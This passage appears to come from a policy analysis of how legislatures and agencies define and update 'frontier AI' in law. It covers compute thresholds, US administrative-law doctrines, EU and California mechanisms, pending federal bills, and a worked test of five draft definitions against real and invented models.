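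New York's original bill exempted accredited universities engaged in academic research. Its drafters foresaw that a university might train a model and then sell it, so the bill would have made anyone who acquired all the rights to the model responsible for it. But a company could easily have avoided those duties if the university kept a few rights, for example by granting the company a broad license instead of selling the model. The university would have stayed exempt to the extent that its own work was academic.

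Few universities could have afforded to train a frontier model for a company in this way. More could as computing gets cheaper, and any law that exempts institutions by name or type would have the same weakness. Drug sellers have long marketed their products as "research chemicals", but the label does not get them a DEA registration, which is tied to a named researcher, a place and a stated purpose. An AI exemption could be tied to the same three things and end when anyone uses the model commercially.

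## Deciding who may change the definition, and how fast

Almost any definition of frontier AI will become outdated as developers advance, so someone has to be able to revise it. A legislature can pass a new statute, let an agency revise the definition, write a formula that updates the threshold automatically, or set a date when the definition expires.

### Four ways to keep up

Congress can write a bill quickly, but passing one takes much longer. The House sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced it in July 2026, seven weeks after the discussion draft, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, calls fast for Congress. The bill went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Moving the fentanyl class from an emergency order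 to a permanent statute took more than seven years. States can be quicker. New York amended its RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it.

A federal agency that wants to change a rule normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them, publishes the final rule and waits another 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. If the rule is economically important, a White House office also reviews it, which typically adds several months. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites estimates of six months to more than four years for the whole process. The Food and Drug Administration estimates that its rules take 3.5 years on average, and the Department of Transportation estimates 1.5 years for its own, though a small change to a definition might take less time.

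An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause", for example in an emergency. The Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait when it tightened its limits on AI chips in October 2023. For decades the Agriculture Department used the same exception to issue weekly limits on crop sales, because nobody could predict the weather and the market a month ahead. Congress can also let an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterward.

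A threshold set by formula can change without any updating procedure, but the legislature has to decide in advance what it should track. Suppose a statute starts at 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold rises fourfold a year to keep pace with the largest training runs, it will reach about 10^29 after five years. If it instead halves every nine months to track the falling amount of compute needed for a fixed ability, it will drop to about 10^24. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of 100,000. An error in the assumed rate also compounds. If the compute needed for that ability halved only every 18 months, the second threshold would be ten times too low after five years.

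Congress can also tie a definition to a standard that another organization keeps up to date. The legal definition of "drug" refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, including future editions. Agency rules must instead name a particular version. An AI statute could likewise adopt a standards body's test of hacking ability, although AI companies might then help write the test that determines whether the law covers them.

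American chemicals law treats a substance as new if it is missing from a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps, so what counts as new changes with the list. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that a law could cover AI models whose abilities regulators do not yet understand, and stop covering each one once they do. Somebody would still have to decide when a model is understood well enough. A well-understood model can also be dangerous, so this approach suits testing duties better than security rules.

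An expiry date is meant to make the legislature review the definition, but the legislature may fail to do so. The statute behind civilian export controls expired in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls going until Congress replaced the statute in 2018. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a safer arrangement, under which the old compute threshold would have stayed in force if the state agency had not set a new one by 2027.

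| Method | Typical time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| New statute | A few months to several years | The legislature, with the governor or president |
| Ordinary agency rule | Six months to more than four years | The agency, after public comment |
| Rule with a good-cause waiver | Potentially days or weeks | The agency, which may have to justify the shortcut in court |
| Formula | None | The legislature, in advance |
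| Expiry date | Fixed in advance | The legislature, if it acts |

### What US courts let an agency decide

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency make rules only if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935.

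Drug law produced a demanding case because an agency's decision in that field can send people to prison. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), two people convicted of making a designer drug called Euphoria argued that Congress could not let officials create crimes through temporary scheduling. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It left open whether Congress must give more guidance for criminal rules than for other rules, because the conditions for temporary scheduling gave enough guidance under either standard. A defendant could also challenge the order at trial.

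An agency's power to move a compute threshold, enforced by civil penalties, should easily survive a nondelegation challenge if the statute states the threshold's purpose. Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter test in a 2019 dissent, under which Congress would make all the important policy choices and agencies would only fill in details. The Court declined to tighten the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about telephone subsidies. A drafter who also wants to satisfy Gorsuch's test can write the threshold's purpose and starting number into the statute.

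An agency also has to show that Congress gave it the power it is using. For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means and follow the agency's reading only if its reasoning persuades them.

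*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with a case about electric motors. Congress told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for any "small electric motor", but its definition of the term left room for dispute. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower isn't small. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the rule because it found the statute unclear and the department's reading reasonable.

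Today the department would first have to argue that its power to set standards includes the power to define the motors. If that argument failed, the court would compare the two definitions and choose the one that fitted the statute better. The manufacturers could win even if the department's definition was reasonable.

"Frontier model" is at least as unclear as "small electric motor". Suppose Congress covered any model that performs as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, and an agency announced that the 2027 equivalent was 2×10^25 FLOP. Unless the statute told the agency to set that number, a developer that trained a model with 3×10^25 FLOP could ask a court to reject it. Justice Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, predicted that courts would now play a commanding role in deciding which rules constrain AI. According to the paper, Kagan somewhat overstated this, because the ruling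 does not affect definitions that Congress explicitly tells an agency to write. But an agency unsure of its power may choose a cautious definition to avoid a lawsuit.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts also look for clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims authority over a matter of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a little-used section of the Clean Air Act did not let the EPA push power companies away from coal. Van Arsdale and Frazier think defining frontier AI could plausibly count as a major question in some settings. Adjusting a threshold in an AI statute probably would not, but an agency that used an older law written for another purpose to license every large model would be much more likely to lose in court.

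### Wording that protects the power to update

The safest clause names the agency and the term, and uses the word "define". Under the federal pesticide law, for example, pests include any organism that "the Administrator declares to be a pest". President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis," the technical conditions for its reporting duties. Congress could copy that wording into a statute.

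The clause should also specify what the agency may change. An agency authorized to adjust "the quantity of computing power" could not switch to a test of a model's abilities if compute stopped being a useful measure. If Congress wants to allow that, the clause should say the agency may raise, lower or replace the threshold. A very broad power brings back the constitutional objections, so the clause should also state a purpose, such as covering models that could cause mass casualties, and list the evidence the agency must consider.

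### Europe's amending power and California's review

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks. It makes both kinds of change through delegated acts, which change details of an EU law without a new vote on the whole law. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. Either can block the change or revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

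The Commission does not appear to have used this power by early December 2026, and the threshold is still 10^25. It has needed the power less than an American agency would, because it can designate a model below the threshold and exempt a developer above it. But each of those decisions covers only one model, so if the number of models above 10^25 grows as forecasters expect, the Commission will have to either raise the threshold or hear many requests for exemption.

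Congress could not copy the European veto exactly. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot cancel an agency's decision without passing a measure and sending it to the president. Congress can still use a fast procedure to overturn a new rule within a limited period, but the president can veto that measure, and will usually want to if the rule came from the president's own administration.

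California's SB 53 gives no agency the power to change its definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department has to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders could verify that it does. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

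Only a new bill can put a recommendation into effect, and the governor can veto it. This makes the review slow, but it still requires someone to publish evidence about the threshold every year, and the legislature can act within months if it agrees. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out the law will matter well beyond the state. If California alone changed the threshold it shares with New York and Illinois, developers would face two different thresholds.

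### The federal bills

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI proposals before it: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. None is law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced in the next Congress.

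The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan sponsored with the Republican Jay Obernolte, contains the most detailed updating power. The bill defines a frontier model much as California does (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) puts the threshold at 10^26 operations. To count as "large," a developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

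A new under secretary of commerce could increase any of these numbers by regulation, after public comment. The under secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule. The same delay once made new computer export limits obsolete by the time they took effect. At the Transportation Department's average rulemaking pace, an increase would take about two years in all, during which the largest training runs could grow 16-fold.

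The under secretary could not lower the numbers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another forum post, criticizes this restriction. It looks like a mistake, because the bill also requires the under secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". As algorithms improve, covering those models would require a lower threshold.

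The July bill handles altered models better than the state laws do. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new risk assessment, such as releasing the model's weights or adding a feature. It also requires the under secretary to publish detailed criteria within 180 days. Because Congress would have explicitly required those criteria, *Loper Bright* should not put them at risk.

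*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers that the three December proposals would create, but not how they define a covered model or how that definition would be updated. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The definition matters far more under that bill than under California's law, because a model that meets it could not go on sale without approval.

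The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how quickly a developer's models gain abilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes" but doesn't explain how. Most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment. If developers keep increasing their training compute four- to fivefold a year, the largest runs will grow eight- to elevenfold in that time. A threshold set to match the frontier when the Act passed would be out of date by the time those measures took effect.

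Two other bills show how much Congress might delegate. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A joint resolution needs votes in both chambers and the president's signature, so it is hardly easier to pass than a statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), by contrast, provides for the designation of covered models.

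### Speed, accountability and lobbying

Officials can move fastest when no statute sets the procedure. The NSA can change its classified threshold without asking for public comment. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. No agency could finish an ordinary rule that quickly. But a company that objects has no published proposal to answer, and the public cannot tell whether officials picked the right companies.

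An agency that can change the threshold will also hear mostly from companies whose models are near it, and those companies know more about their models than the agency does. Their influence can push the threshold up, as happened with the export limits on computers, which the government raised repeatedly, partly to protect American manufacturers. Large developers could also press for a lower threshold that would burden smaller rivals.

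Lobbyists can still influence the number when legislators set it, as the rewriting of SB 1047 showed. Hashim wrote that Anthropic's leaked draft reads as if the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. Definitions also change without explanation. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. By July, that floor applied only to the heavier duties.

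An agency that changes the definition through rulemaking must publish its proposal and respond to significant comments, and a court can throw out a change that the evidence does not support. A legislature does not have to justify its changes this way. On balance, an agency is the better body to set a threshold that needs changing every year or two, provided the agency can lower the threshold as well as raise it. If it can only raise the threshold, companies that want less regulation can lobby for an increase, and everyone else can only try to stop them.

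State law offers some protection against a federal threshold that is too high. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it would have overridden state AI laws so broadly. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could keep a lower threshold if the federal one stayed too high.

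Lowering the threshold should also be faster than raising it, because missing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than covering a harmless one. An agency should have to complete the full comment process to raise the threshold, but it should be able to lower it quickly for a fixed period while it prepares a permanent rule, much as the DEA can temporarily control a new drug. Developers would need a few months to comply. The statute should allow only one extension, so that the temporary rule does not drag on as the fentanyl order did.

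## Testing a draft definition against real models

Correcting an enacted definition can take years, so a drafter should look for mistakes before the legislature votes. Parliament took almost three years to narrow the British definition of synthetic cannabinoids, which had also covered other medicines. Checking the wording against a pharmacy's stock list might have revealed some of those medicines beforehand. A drafter of an AI law can similarly test a definition on a handful of models.

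### The procedure

1. State the law's purpose in one sentence. Collect hard cases, such as models near the line, cheap copies and old models. Invent a case if no real one fits.
2. Decide whether the law ought to cover each case before rereading the draft.
3. Have two people apply the exact wording separately, using the low and high ends of any uncertain figure. If they disagree, or the answer changes with the figure, record it as unclear.
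4. List wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions separately, because they harm different people.
5. For each model the draft covers, find the cheapest lawful redesign that would take it outside, and estimate what the developer would lose.
6. Repeat the test with figures for two years ahead. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. A leading run of 10^27 FLOP today would become 2.5×10^28, or 250 times California's threshold.

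Using two readers is worthwhile because even the government's own chemists disagreed about XLR-11, and it is better to discover such a disagreement while drafting the law than at a trial.

### What outsiders know about training compute

Many developers don't publish their training compute, so others have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the group prefers to calculate compute from the model's size and training data. Otherwise, it works from the hardware, assuming that chips reach 30 to 50 percent of their top speed. If a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

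Epoch AI expects 90 percent of the training compute estimates it labels "confident" to be within a factor of 3 of the truth. The factor is 10 for "likely" estimates and 31 for "speculative" ones. Estimates based on benchmarks are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch tried that method on Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model known to have used 7.9×10^24 FLOP, it estimated 1.5×10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 although the true figure is below it.

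| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | About 5×10^26 | Largest known run |
| Grok 3 (xAI, February 2025) | 4.6×10^26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | 1.5×10^26 | Speculative; probably 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, February 2025) | 6.4×10^25 | Low precision, and disputed |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | No figure | Very likely less than GPT-4.5 |
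| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu, 2024) | 3.6×10^25 | Low precision |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1×10^25 | Low precision |

These estimates all come from Epoch. Even a threefold error would leave Grok 3 above 10^26, but Claude Opus 4 could be above or below it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that published estimates usually count only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. The legal total, which includes later training, may therefore be higher.

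Grok 4 still had the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary in September 2026, more than a year after its release. Newer models have probably passed it, since David Sacks put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP in November. The test below uses his figure for Claude Fable 5.2. That model set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of general capability in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

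### Five drafts and their results

Suppose the law's purpose is to cover models that noticeably raise the chance of an incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. The five drafts simplify real laws and proposals:

- Compute alone: anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP.
- Compute and revenue: the same, but only if the developer and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.
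- Rebuttable presumption: anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer shows that it is much less capable than the leading models. Unlike the EU's law, this draft gives no power to designate models below the line.
- Agency designation: any model that an agency's tests show can build working attacks on widely used software, or can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.
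- Equal performance: any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, any model that scores as well on common benchmarks as one of those, and any model fine-tuned or distilled from a covered model.

The first three count only the compute that the developer itself used.

Four of the cases are invented. A small firm uses 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune an open model, originally trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, to review contracts. Another company uses 1.2×10^23 FLOP to distill a frontier model into a mathematics tutor. A third runs five specialized models, each trained with 8×10^24 FLOP. Each is unimpressive on general benchmarks, but together they can break into networks that none of them could enter alone. A start-up with no sales uses 2×10^26 FLOP to train a model that is as capable as the leading models.

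| Case | Should the law cover it? | Compute alone | Compute and revenue | Rebuttable presumption | Agency designation | Equal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5, as of August 2025 | Yes, ahead of GPT-4.5 | Unclear; may cover only GPT-4.5 | Unclear; may cover only GPT-4.5 | Probably, along with GPT-4.5 | Depends on the tests | Yes |
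| GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model | Yes | Probably not (wrong) | Probably not (wrong) | Unclear | Yes | Very likely |
| Mathematics tutor (invented) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes (wrong) |
| Contract reviewer (invented) | No | No | No | No | Yes, if tested (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |
| Five models together (invented) | Yes | No (wrong) | No (wrong) | No (wrong) | No (wrong) | No (wrong) |
| Grok 4, as of December 2026 | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Yes, until the developer rebuts it | Probably not | Yes (wrong) |
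| Start-up without sales (invented) | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The expected answer for Grok 4 is open to argument. People can now download a better hacking model for free, so regulating Grok 4 would prevent little harm. But Grok 4 is as dangerous as it was in 2025, so a drafter who wanted to cover every model above a fixed level of danger might include it.

Adding the revenue condition changed no results until the start-up joined the list. When two drafts give the same result in every case, the drafter needs another case where their results differ.

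### A stronger model with less compute

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI put more effort into reasoning training, which follows pre-training and teaches a model to work through problems before answering. Reasoning training let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, scored 147.4.

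Outsiders can't tell whether a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covered GPT-4.5. Epoch's estimate of 6.4×10^25 puts it below the threshold. But *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts its pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, which would be about 2.1×10^26. If the lower figure is right, the threshold missed both GPT-4.5 and its stronger successor, GPT-5. If the higher one is right, it covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, which would have fallen below it by using less than half as much compute.

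GPT-4.5 may not have been the best coding model of its time. Epoch analyst Josh You told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

A legal threshold offers little protection when the change that gets a model under it also cuts the developer's costs. The cheapest such change would have saved OpenAI money. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on the new reasoning methods can match the results of $200 million of pre-training with $20 million. OpenAI had commercial reasons to make this change even before California enacted its threshold.

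Epoch expected this to be temporary, because reasoning training would soon make up so much of the total that expanding it would be expensive too. It also thought OpenAI had probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 when experiments were included. A law that counted experiments might have ranked the two models correctly, but the developer would have had to decide which experiments belonged to which model.

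### A capable model below the line

GLM 5.3 is a harder problem for a compute threshold. According to Bogaart and colleagues, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users.

GLM 5.3's training compute is uncertain, but older models give a rough range. GLM-4-Plus, from the same company, used about 3.6×10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the Commission's formula. A threshold of 10^26 would probably miss GLM 5.3 at either end of that range, and 10^25 would cover it only at the upper end.

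Lowering the threshold further would bring in models that are not at the frontier. To be sure of covering a strong model trained with as little compute as V3, the legislature would have to set the threshold near 3×10^24. That would also cover Qwen-2.5 72B, a 2024 model that nobody would now place at the frontier. A compute threshold can't separate the two, because V3, the newer model, is far more capable for a similar amount of compute.

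Agency designation would cover GLM 5.3 if the agency tested models that nobody had submitted. The agency could download an open-weight model and start testing it. The Center for Data Innovation favors something close to this draft. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. A developer could escape such a definition only by making its model worse at the tested task or by dividing the work among several models, as the invented company did.

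### A comparison that gets easier to meet

The equal-performance draft covers both GPT-5 and GLM 5.3, but it would soon cover many ordinary models too, because it covers any model that performs as well as even the weakest model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP.

Grok 4 scored about 27 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The best scores have lately risen by 14 points a year, so the gap is almost two years of progress, though the comparison is approximate. Epoch AI has also found that open models that run on a personal computer match frontier capabilities less than a year after they first appear. By the summer of 2026, a model that hobbyists ran at home might have matched Grok 4, and that model's developer would have had the same duties as Anthropic. Each large training run with disappointing results could lower the standard further.

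A drafter could fix this by naming one model for comparison and letting an agency replace it each year. The clause on derived models needs a separate fix. Deleting it would exempt the mathematics tutor, but the contract reviewer would still be covered because it performs as well as the frontier model it came from. Agency designation would also wrongly cover the contract reviewer, because it keeps the original model's hacking ability. Both drafts need an exemption for fine-tuners who neither remove safeguards nor add a dangerous ability.

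### How the failures would appear in practice

If developers were avoiding a compute threshold, many models would fall just below it and few just above. A regulator enforcing the compute-only draft would never see this pattern, because developers below 10^26 would not have to report anything. The drafter could require a one-line notice from anyone who passes 5×10^25. Outside estimates could not replace those notices. If an estimate of 9×10^25 may be wrong by a factor of 3, the true figure could be anywhere from 3×10^25 to 2.7×10^26.

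The same draft would also leave the regulator with many files on old models like Grok 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027, with a range of 10 to 80. It counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A law that counted such versions separately would produce more filings.

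If the definition had a revenue condition, a powerful model from a company with no sales would be the warning sign. An established company could also fund a separate laboratory that it did not control, and the laboratory could release its first model before it had a year of revenue to count. The established company would mostly have to pay legal fees and give up some control over the research.

The rebuttable presumption would bring a surge of exemption requests. In mid-2025, Epoch listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, including one from the Saudi oil company Aramco, and could not confidently rule out another 22. Newer models have since outclassed all 33. If the regulator granted nearly every request, the threshold would be too low. Refusing nearly all of them would mean either that the threshold was about right or that the burden of proof was too heavy, and the regulator would have to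 read the refusals to find out which. Developers would also have a reason to submit the test results that made their models look least capable, so the regulator should run some tests itself.

Failures of agency designation would be harder to notice, because a capable model that nobody has tested creates no legal duties or paperwork. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the best open-weight model was about as good at hacking as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. If the agency took longer than that to designate a closed model, people might already be able to download an equally capable one. The statute should require the agency to publish how many models are waiting and how long each decision takes, which it can do without revealing its tests.

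Under the equal-performance draft, many small companies would ask the regulator whether they were covered. Some developers might stop publishing the benchmark scores needed to apply the definition.

All five drafts missed the group of cooperating models, and incident reports would not reveal the gap if only developers of covered models had to file them. Agency designation is the easiest draft to repair. It could let the agency test "a model, or a set of models that a developer runs together". Adding up compute across the set would work badly in the other drafts, because the five invented models total only 4×10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold, while a harmless office program that calls several large models could exceed it.
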